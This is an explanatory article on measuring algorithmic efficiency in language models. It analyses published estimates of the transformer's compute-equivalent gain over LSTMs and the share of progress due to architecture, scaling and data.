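# How much architecture has contributed to algorithmic progress in language models

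## How efficiency gains in language models are measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build one mainly through pre-training, in which they run the network over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give more probability to what actually comes next. The computation pre-training needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen steeply since the early 2010s. The design of the networks changed over the same years. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which soon displaced recurrent networks as the leading language models.

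Researchers disagree about how much of the efficiency gains came from architecture, meaning the layout of the computation inside the network, and how much came from better training methods and better text. The disagreement bears on whether researchers could still find another architectural gain as large as the transformer's.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the largest model in that study had 1.5 billion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are used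 for any given token. This design is called mixture of experts.

Pre-trained models are usually scored by their loss on a test text. At each position, the model assigns some probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss at that position is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over all positions, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A model with a loss of 3.0 does about as well as one that, at each position, divides its probability equally among 20 tokens, including the correct one. This number, 20, is the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Older papers mostly report perplexity.

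Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The formula C ≈ 6ND approximates it, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of 6. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. For Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out the part of a transformer's work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. This part is minor for many models, but some studies count it, including *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025).

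Loss falls with training compute in a regular way:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. A and α come from fitting the curve to real training runs, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of a current design on a public web corpus and arrived at E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. On that curve, going from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP lowers the loss from about 4.2 to 3.7. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above 1.9, and halving that remainder takes about 1,700 times the compute.

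Exponents this small are typical. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves without a floor and found that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5 percent. Halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The result was useful because the relationship held over many orders of magnitude, which let developers predict the loss of an expensive model from a series of cheap ones.

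### The LSTM and the transformer

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which means it processes text one token at a time, in order, and carries a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. At each step it combines the new token with that memory. Small learned functions called gates control how much of the old memory is kept, how much new information is added, and how much of the result is used to predict the next token. The gates let information last over many more steps than in a plain recurrent network, but anything needed from the first page of a document must still persist in that one memory through every later token. Because each step depends on the output of the previous one, a computer also cannot process all positions in a text at once, which leaves chips built for parallel work partly idle.

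A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its context, instead of a running memory of this kind. The context is the stretch of text it handles at once, which was 1,024 tokens in most of Kaplan's runs. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which begins with an operation called attention. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds a mixture of their values to the token's vector, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. In the standard proportions, attention accounts for a third of a layer's parameters and the feed-forward network for two thirds. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to compute the probabilities for the next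 token. This design lets a token draw directly on another one a thousand places back, and lets the computer process all positions together during training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length.

### Compute-equivalent gain

When a newer method reaches a lower loss than an older one with the same training compute, the difference in loss, say 0.2 nats, is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers therefore convert it into a difference in compute. They plot loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Training each method with several amounts of compute gives two curves that slope down to the right, with the newer method's curve lower and further to the left. At a loss both methods reach, the horizontal distance between the curves shows how many times as much compute the older method needs. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent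 gain. If the newer method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach that loss and the older method needs 10^21, the gain is 10×.

Gundlach and colleagues define the efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the older method, called the reference algorithm, uses compute C, the newer one matches its performance with C/f(C). The gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every compute budget, when the two methods' scaling curves are parallel, and scale-dependent when one curve is steeper.

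Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) call this measure a compute multiplier in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Reflection AI calls it compute efficiency and uses it routinely. The company trains a series of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, with its current method and fits a curve to their losses. It then trains the same series with one thing changed and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new losses. The company adopts a change if it saves compute consistently across model sizes and doesn't harm stability or performance on other tests. It treats differences below 5 percent as noise.

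Because the exponents are small, small differences in loss convert into large efficiency gains. On the transformer curve above, with α = 0.093, a change that removes a tenth of the reducible loss is worth about 3.1×. With an exponent of 0.050, the same change would be worth about 8×. Errors in the fitted exponent therefore affect the estimated gain, as does poor tuning of the older method. If the older method's learning rate is wrong, its loss curve sits too high and the newer method's gain is overstated. Chen and colleagues guard against this by fitting a separate set of training choices for every architecture they compare. This takes a lot of compute, and few studies of older architectures have been able to do it thoroughly.

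Compute is measured in operations, not hours or dollars, so how efficiently a model uses its hardware doesn't affect the result. An LSTM that leaves half a chip idle is rated no worse for it, and FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on graphics processors, doesn't count as a gain because the number of operations stays the same. People who run AI companies often think in terms of money instead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explaining a 2× compute multiplier as the same coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. By that measure, better use of the hardware is also a gain, but the post warns that some of it may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60.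 That recovery could be counted as a 1.5× improvement in methods, but it is already included in the growth in the number of chips.

Effective compute is the compute actually spent multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A developer who spends 10^24 FLOP with methods 10× better than the reference algorithm has 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, the amount the reference algorithm would have needed for the same result. According to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, this measure is misleading for distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks very efficient only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation does not raise the capabilities that the largest models can reach.

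### Five sources of improvement

Architecture is one of five possible sources of better performance. It includes changes as large as the step from LSTM to transformer and smaller ones, such as how a layer rescales its inputs. The training recipe is another source, and covers everything about how to train a given architecture, including the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments over the run, and the parameters' starting values.

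Compute allocation is how training compute is divided between parameters and tokens. Kaplan's 2020 rule put most of any increase into parameters, so ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

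Another factor is data, which covers what text the model sees, how carefully it has been filtered, and how often it repeats. Physical compute is also a factor, and it grows when developers buy more chips and run them for longer. It improves models without making them more efficient, so the measure of efficiency gains is meant to separate it from the other four factors.

Studies define "algorithmic progress" differently, and the term often includes improvements in data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results and could not separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text, so their estimate includes both. Epoch AI's newsletter now prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may not be algorithmic. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separate data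 from everything else, but their "model recipe" combines architecture with the optimizer, initialization and schedule. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses its own categories and puts methods for handling long texts in a separate one, because their value is hard to express in terms of compute.

| Work | Architecture and training recipe | Compute allocation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
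| Ho and colleagues | one total, with a separate estimate for the transformer | part of the total | part of the total, not separable |
| Gundlach and colleagues | separate, by experiment | separate, by calculation | outside the main total; estimates from other studies |
| Patel and Han | one category | best split for every combination, so no gain appears | separate, by experiment |

Loss is also hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the text and the tokens that a model has to predict. A loss of 3.0 on encyclopedia articles is not equivalent to a loss of 3.0 on forum posts. Researchers who compare training texts therefore tend to use tests of ability instead. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, although these give noisier results than loss. Gains on those benchmarks and gains in loss are both expressed as multiples of compute, but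 they may differ even for the same pair of models.

### Shares of a total

Gains from different sources multiply. If a new architecture saves a factor of 10 and a better training recipe saves a factor of 2, the two together should save 20. That makes ordinary percentages useless. Take a total gain of 1,000× of which architecture contributed 10×. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives 1 percent, yet three gains of 10× are all it takes to make 1,000×, so each of the three must be a third. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give the sensible answer:

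log share = log(10) / log(1,000) = 1/3

Experiments are needed to check whether gains multiply, since two improvements can overlap and save less together than the product of their separate gains. An architecture's share of progress also depends on the total it is compared with. On a logarithmic scale, a 10× gain is a third of 1,000×, a quarter of 10,000×, and a smaller share still of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023. The share can therefore shrink just because someone revises the total upwards. It shrinks further if the total includes growth in physical compute. If better methods gave 1,000× and physical compute grew a millionfold, the 10× gain would be a third of the efficiency gain but only a ninth of the growth in effective compute.

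## Early comparisons of transformers with recurrent networks

The earliest figures for how much training computation the transformer saved came from machine translation, the task its inventors first tried it on. Translation researchers scored their systems on shared public tests using BLEU, which measures how much a system's output overlaps with human translations. The 2017 transformer paper also listed the computation used to train the transformer and its rivals, which allowed a rough comparison without training new models.

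### The 61× translation result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how quickly the compute needed to reach a past level of performance falls. Most of their paper is about image recognition, where they retrained a series of networks themselves. They found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. For translation they worked from existing figures. The older system was Seq2Seq, which Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google built from LSTMs in 2014. The newer one was the smaller of the two transformers in the 2017 paper, and the task was English to French. The whole calculation fits on a line:

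4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

The numerator is an earlier OpenAI estimate of Seq2Seq's training compute. The transformer's full training run used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq's performance about 20 percent of the way through.

Without that 20 percent, the ratio would be only 12. Including it is right in principle, since the finished transformer was a much better translator than Seq2Seq. But the comparison counts all of Seq2Seq's training compute, including any spent on a slow final stretch that added little to its score. Hernandez and Brown measured this effect in their image experiments. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44× gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown report no such check for Seq2Seq.

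The compute figures are also less precise than they look. The 2017 paper estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed. This method counts the time chips spend idle as computation. Recurrent networks tend to leave chips idle, so the compute ratio may include some of the transformer's speed advantage, which it is supposed to exclude.

More than the architecture changed between 2014 and 2017. Seq2Seq used whole words as its units and was trained with plain gradient descent. The transformer used word fragments, the Adam optimizer, a learning rate that rose and then fell, and two techniques to reduce overfitting, dropout and label smoothing. Seq2Seq also had no attention. One LSTM encoded the English sentence into a fixed-size memory, and another generated the French from that memory alone. The 61× figure includes the effects of all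 these differences. How much the training recipe contributed is unknown, but in the image experiments a smoother learning-rate schedule alone often raised the measured efficiency by 2 to 4×.

The gain is much smaller when the transformer is compared with a more recent rival, Google's GNMT system of 2016. GNMT was still recurrent, but its decoder already used attention over the source sentence. Training it took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the larger 2017 transformer matched its performance after 68 percent of a 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP training run, which makes the gain 9×. The 61× and 9× gains were measured at different levels of performance, so dividing one by the other doesn't isolate the progress made before the transformer. Still, 9× seems the better guide to the gain from replacing recurrence in translation, because both systems used attention.

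### The 20–50× estimate and a misattributed 60×

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate the transformer's gain at 20 to 50×. They inferred this range from the training compute figures in the same 2017 paper. Their own experiments used transformers of about 50 and 110 million parameters and included no LSTM. For the lower end, they divide 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which they give as the training compute of the best earlier English–French system, by the smaller transformer's 3.3 × 10^18. The result is 23, which they state as at least 20. For the upper end, they divide the 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP of a system called the ConvS2S Ensemble by the larger transformer's 2.3 × 10^19, which gives 52.

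Neither end of the range compares a transformer with an LSTM, because both use the ConvS2S Ensemble as the baseline. ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which processes text through sliding windows and has no recurrence. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so its training compute is the sum of several runs, and comparing it with a single transformer overstates the transformer's advantage. The 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP used for the lower figure is listed in the 2017 paper's table as the ensemble's training compute for English to German, not English to French.

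| Older system | Type | Its training compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute counted (FLOP) | Ratio | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, 2014 | LSTM, no attention | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 61× | Hernandez and Brown |
| GNMT, 2016 | LSTM with attention | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 9× | Hernandez and Brown |
| ConvS2S Ensemble, English–German | convolutional, several models | 7.7 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 23× | Sanderson and colleagues |
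| ConvS2S Ensemble, English–French | convolutional, several models | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 52× | Sanderson and colleagues |

All four rows use the same two transformer runs, so they are not independent evidence. The values range from 9 to 61 largely because the rows use different older systems and points of comparison.

Later work has treated these numbers as firmer than they are. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 20–50× as an estimate of the gain from LSTM to transformer at about 10^19 FLOP. They also write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60× gain to the same step, but Ho and colleagues' estimate is 3× to 46×. The 60× is almost certainly the Seq2Seq result, which Hernandez and Brown round to 60× in their discussion. The mistake matters because Gundlach and colleagues describe their own figure for 2017 budgets, about 77×, as slightly larger than earlier estimates, when it is well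 above the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

### Loss by position in the text

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on text from the same web pages, with the same 1,024-token context, and plotted their loss against the number of parameters. The transformers had lower loss, and the gap widened as the models grew.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also compared the loss at each position in the context. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. The LSTM's loss stopped falling after fewer than 100 tokens, as one would expect from its fixed-size memory, while the transformer's kept falling through the whole context. The transformer's loss fell roughly as a power of the position, and it fell faster in larger models. Transformers also learned short-range patterns earlier in training than long-range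 ones.

The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the context length. In a context of 1,024 tokens, about 90% of positions come after the hundredth, where the LSTM has stopped improving, so the average loss mostly reflects those positions. If the loss were averaged over passages of 100 tokens, the gap between the two models would be much smaller.

The experiment gives no compute-equivalent gain because its horizontal axis shows parameters, not compute. This may matter less than it seems, since LSTMs and transformers both use each parameter about once per token, so models of equal size need about the same compute per token. But total compute also depends on how long each model trained, which Kaplan and colleagues do not report for the LSTMs. They also found that transformers that run the same layers repeatedly did slightly better than standard ones at equal parameter counts but slightly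 worse at equal compute, so the choice of axis can change which architecture ranks higher.

### Whether architecture changes the scaling exponent

If LSTMs keep falling further behind transformers as models grow, the two architectures may have different scaling exponents, in which case the transformer's gain would depend on scale. Early evidence from several tasks is mixed.

The clearest evidence that the two architectures scale differently comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks at Amazon to predict the next stretch of an audio signal from what came before, using 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. The networks had the same input and output parts, with either a stack of LSTM layers or a stack of transformer layers between them. For each architecture, they trained models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the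 lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. Both fitted curves levelled off at the same irreducible loss, 0.306, but the scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the part of the loss above 0.306 would take 63.5 times as much compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times as much with transformers.

LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the curves cross. If C* is the compute at the crossing, the gain from the transformer when the LSTM uses compute C is

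f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 − 0.167/0.197) ≈ (C/C*)^0.15

On these numbers, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.4, so at a million times the compute of the crossing point, the transformer would be ahead by about 8×. The gain therefore grows slowly with scale, and the estimate of that growth depends on a small difference between two fitted slopes, for which Droppo and Elibol give no margin of error. They also describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models. If that schedule suited transformers better, it could have produced some of the difference.

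*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments, run at Baidu, used roughly 50 years of GPU time and searched for the best-fitting model at each training set size. Within a task, better architectures lowered the whole error curve but did not change its slope. The language modelling experiments used only LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which are both recurrent, so their similar scaling is weak evidence about how a network without recurrence would scale.

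Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to the question. They compared three translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. Two were transformers, and the third was a hybrid in which a transformer read the source sentence and an LSTM wrote the translation. They fitted the loss with

L(D) = a·(1/D + k)^p

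where D is here the number of sentence pairs and k reflects the limited capacity of the model. The constants a and k differed between models, but one exponent p, of about 1/4, fitted all three. While data is the bottleneck, a worse architecture can then catch up by training on a fixed multiple of the data, whatever the target loss. A model whose constant a is 10 percent higher needs about 1.5 times as much.

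This is weaker evidence against the speech result than it may appear, because the half of the hybrid that reads the source is a transformer. Bansal and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the pattern would hold for very different classes of architecture. The exponent also measures scaling with data rather than compute. Two architectures can learn equally fast from additional text even if one needs a much larger model to do it, and the extra parameters would show up only in the compute curve.

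Sequence length may also account for some of the disagreement. The German–English training set that Hestness and colleagues used averages about 29 tokens per sentence, well inside the range where LSTMs and transformers predicted equally well in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. The speech models received 100 measurements per second, so a five-second command is a sequence of 500. If the LSTM's weakness is long-range memory, the slopes should be similar in translation and different in speech, which is roughly what these studies found. However, none of them tested this by varying sequence length, and the 9× gain over GNMT would need another explanation because it also comes from translating single sentences.

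Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer among the innovations that help mainly at high compute, for two reasons. Droppo and Elibol found LSTMs more efficient at small sizes, and transformers process their input in parallel. But parallel processing saves time without reducing the number of operations, so it gives no reason to expect a compute-equivalent gain that grows with scale. For language modelling itself, whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute stayed largely an open question until 2025, when Gundlach and colleagues fitted compute curves for both architectures on the same text.

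## The statistical estimate from 231 published models

Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to results that other researchers had published between 2012 and 2023, without training any models themselves. They used the fitted constants to estimate the rate of progress and the transformer's contribution to it. The paper's March 2024 preprint and the version revised later that year for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, give different figures for the transformer.

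### The data and the formula

The results are perplexities on three standard texts. Penn Treebank is a small, old collection of newspaper articles. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles and share one test set, but WikiText-103 has far more training text. Ho and colleagues found about 410 models in 226 papers. Only 231 had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size required by the formula. The main fits use at most three models from any one paper, so that papers with many variants of one design don't get too much weight.

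The formula starts from the law that Hoffmann's team fitted to transformers for the Chinchilla work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first fraction is the error that comes from having too few parameters, and the second is the error that comes from having too little text. Ho and colleagues add the assumption that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more, at a steady yearly rate:

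N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. If b were 0.69, one token in 2020 would be equivalent to two tokens in 2019. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

In the preferred fit, a is about −0.01 per year and b is about 1.27, which gives a halving time of 6.6 months. Refitting on 100 random resamples of the data gives a median halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

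Taken literally, these constants mean that all the progress came from better use of text rather than parameters. The split is fragile, because a higher a and a lower b fit the data almost as well. Anson Ho, one of the paper's first authors, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the estimated gain to parameters but changed the total much less.

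The data were too limited to estimate the irreducible loss E precisely, so the main fits set it to zero. A fit that included E gave a similar halving time of 5.4 months.

D is the size of the training set, not the number of tokens the model processed. Some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the same small text, so 6ND badly understates the training compute for those models. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0. Discounting repeated passes gave 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on what they assumed for papers that don't report the number of passes.

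### Choosing among 90 specifications

Theory doesn't determine which constants should differ between the three texts, or whether progress should act on parameters, text or both. Ho and colleagues therefore tried 15 versions of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty that keeps the constants small, for 90 combinations. They compared the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to every model except one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for each model in turn.

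Ho and colleagues chose version 7, which gives each text its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Its mean squared error is about 0.048, so it typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22 nats. Version 10 had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but it produces a separate rate of progress for each text, and the researchers preferred a single rate.

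The headline figure of roughly eight months comes from pooling the different versions, which gives a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

### From eight months to 22,000×

The total of about 22,000× for 2014 to 2023 assumes a constant halving time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years (2^14.4 ≈ 22,000). Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say their data contain no gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×.

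The data could hardly show such a gain, because someone would have needed to train a 2014-style model with thousands of times more compute than a modern model of equal quality, and nobody in 2014 had that kind of budget. The extrapolation is therefore never checked against the data. Some old methods may work well only in small models, and some new ones only in large models. Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

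As a more direct check, Ho and colleagues also picked two levels of performance, those of the transformers Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and tracked how much compute later models needed to reach them. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one level and every 16.6 months for the other. Over nine years, those rates would compound to about 600× and 90×. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these estimates because each series covers only a few years and a handful of models, and the result depends on the level chosen. Still, the estimates suggest a total far below 22,000×.

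The paper estimates that physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying that by the gain from better methods gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Better methods account for a little over 40% of this increase on a logarithmic scale.

### One constant for the transformer

The formula so far has no place for architecture. To estimate the transformer's gain, Ho and colleagues add one constant, s:

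L = s·(A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β) for transformers

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β for everything else

The data contain 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The constant s multiplies the whole loss and is the same for every transformer, regardless of size or date. The fitting procedure keeps s between 0 and 1, so the result could only favour the transformer, though the estimate is well below 1.

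In the NeurIPS version, s is about 0.946, so a transformer's loss is 5.4% lower than that of a non-transformer with the same number of parameters, amount of training text and date. To convert this into a compute-equivalent gain, Ho and colleagues calculate how far N and D could shrink before the transformer lost its advantage.

| | Preprint, March 2024 (95% intervals) | NeurIPS version (90% intervals) |
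|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred fit | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) |
| Cut in loss from the transformer | 4.6% (3.0–7.0) | 5.4% (3.8–6.9) |
| Transformer's gain at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2× (3.3–45.7) | 9.6× (4.3–34.5) |
| Transformer's gain at 10^22 FLOP | 6.6× (3.2–28.2) | 8.4× (4.2–19.5) |
| Log share of total gain | about 20% | about 23% |
| Gain from Chinchilla's compute allocation | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |

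Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors between the preprint and the NeurIPS paper. The NeurIPS paper's conclusion still gives the preprint's interval for the transformer's gain, 3× to 46×.

The bottom row comes from a separate comparison of two published scaling laws. Its low and high ends are for models the size of GPT-2 (2019) and PaLM (2022). Compute allocation looks like a minor source of progress in the NeurIPS version, at under 5% of the log total, and a moderate one in the preprint, at up to 14%.

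The transformer's 23% is log(9.6)/log(20,000), but the halving times in the NeurIPS version allow very different nine-year totals:

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Total over nine years | Log share of a 9.6× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | fast end, preferred fit | 7 billion× | 10% |
| 6.1 months | median, preferred fit | 210,000× | 18% |
| 7.5 months | median, all versions | 22,000× | 23% |
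| 11.3 months | slow end, preferred fit | 750× | 34% |
| 22.5 months | slow end, all versions | 28× | 68% |

Allowing for the uncertainty in the 9.6× figure would widen the range further. The paper supports the claim that the transformer was a substantial part of the progress, but its estimate is too uncertain to show whether that part was a tenth or a half.

### Why a 5.4% lower loss is worth 9.6×

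A cut of 5.4% is worth almost ten times the compute because the fitted curve is so flat. If loss falls as C^(−c), a gain of G lowers it by the factor G^(−c), so the two published numbers imply

c = −ln(0.946)/ln(9.6) ≈ 0.025

On a curve this flat, increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss by about 5.5%. The transformer lowers it by 5.4%, so it is equivalent to slightly less than a tenfold increase in compute.

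Doubling the exponent to 0.05 would reduce the gain from 9.6× to its square root, 3.1×. Ho and colleagues cite a similar exponent, 0.048, from Kaplan's work. They describe their own curve as falling roughly as C^(−1/20), also an exponent of 0.05, but this seems to be an average of the separate exponents for parameters and text, 0.083 and 0.030. When parameters and text grow together, each supplies only half of the growth in compute, so the exponent for compute is about half that average. The fitted curve is therefore about as flat as the 9.6× gain implies.

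Ho and colleagues doubt that leaving out the irreducible loss explains the flatness, because including it gave very similar exponents, 0.085 and 0.028.

About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The 8.4× gain at 10^22 FLOP is therefore better supported than the 9.6× gain at 10^25, a thousand times the top of that range. The gain is larger at 10^25 only because a sum of two power laws gets flatter as N and D increase. The constant s is the same at every scale, so the increase is not evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

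### What one constant leaves out

If transformers have a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs, as Droppo and Elibol found in speech, then no single constant can describe their advantage, because it would be too high for small models and too low for large ones. Version 13 of the formula allows for this by giving transformers their own exponents. The main text of the NeurIPS paper says that version 7 beat version 13 in cross-validation, but in the paper's table of errors, version 13 has the lower error at all six penalty strengths. Its best result is 0.0438, against 0.0468 for version 7. The difference is small, and Ho and colleagues treat a larger one, between versions 7 and 10, as unimportant. So the data don't establish that transformers scale differently, but they give no grounds for ruling it out.

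They do report that letting the exponents change gradually over time adds little. That test concerns a slow drift shared by all architectures, so it would not detect a jump when researchers switched architectures.

The yearly trend can also absorb gains that belong to the transformer. The earliest modern, text-generating transformer in the data dates from 2018, so being a transformer largely coincides with being recent. In the cross-validation table, giving transformers their own exponents without a yearly trend lowers the best error from 0.063 to 0.057, which is more than a third of the improvement that version 7 gets from its trend. Once the formula includes the trend, the same change lowers the error by only 0.003, so the trend can account for much of what distinguishes transformers in these data.

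Adding the constant s also changes the estimated trend. The fitted constants now imply a halving time of about 3.4 months, roughly half as long as before, and parameters that become less useful every year. Neither result is believable, and accounting for the transformer separately should make the remaining progress look slower, not faster. Because the trend changes, the 23% share divides a gain from one fit by a total from other fits that are inconsistent with it. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the trend from the non-transformers alone, but this left only half the data, and the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months.

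Other changes came at about the same time as the transformer and could inflate the constant. In one LSTM, switching from whole words to word fragments lowered perplexity by about 30%, or 0.36 nats. At a loss of 3.0, the transformer's 5.4% gain is only 0.16 nats. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the switch may exaggerate progress from the first GPT model onwards. Adjusting for vocabulary size hardly changed their estimate of the halving time, but they don't report the same check for the transformer's gain.

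Changing the training text had effects of the same order. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change in data equals nearly four years of progress. The formula would count it as better methods.

Context length, by contrast, probably makes the estimate of the transformer's contribution too low, since tests on short passages would miss much of its advantage. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length. They roughly estimate that longer contexts lowered losses each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

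Transformers also made it practical to use far more chips at once. The resulting growth in N and D counts as scale in the formula, although Ho and colleagues note that the architecture may have made some of that growth possible. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI says the model cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations. That caution should also apply to the paper's estimate for the transformer, the most prominent of those innovations.

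### Dividing the gains between scale and methods

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement between pairs of well-known models came from scale and how much from better methods. The answer depends on which change is counted first. Suppose that scaling up an old model lowers its loss from 5.0 to 4.0, that new methods alone lower it to 4.6, and that both together lower it to 3.8. If scale is counted first, it accounts for 1.0 of the total drop of 1.2, and the methods account for 0.2. If the methods are counted first, they account for 0.4 and scale for 0.8.

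Shapley values, a technique from game theory, solve this problem by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the example, scale accounts for 0.9 of the total reduction of 1.2 (75%) and methods for 0.3 (25%). Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had used the technique for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, where the fitted formula was also nonlinear and ratios of coefficients could not give the shares. They found that methods and compute had contributed about equally, with methods more important in the early years.

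For language models, the NeurIPS version gives these shares, among others:

| From → to | More parameters | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) → transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| LSTM (2016) → Gopher | 68.8% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |
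| Transformer (2018) → Gopher | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Gopher is a large DeepMind model from 2021. The table has no column for better use of parameters because that share was almost always zero. From all the pairs, Ho and colleagues conclude that scale explains 60 to 95% of the performance gains and better methods explain 5 to 40%. The share from better methods shrank over time, which they think is most likely because spending on compute began growing faster around 2018, since the rate of algorithmic progress shows no clear drop after the transformer appeared.

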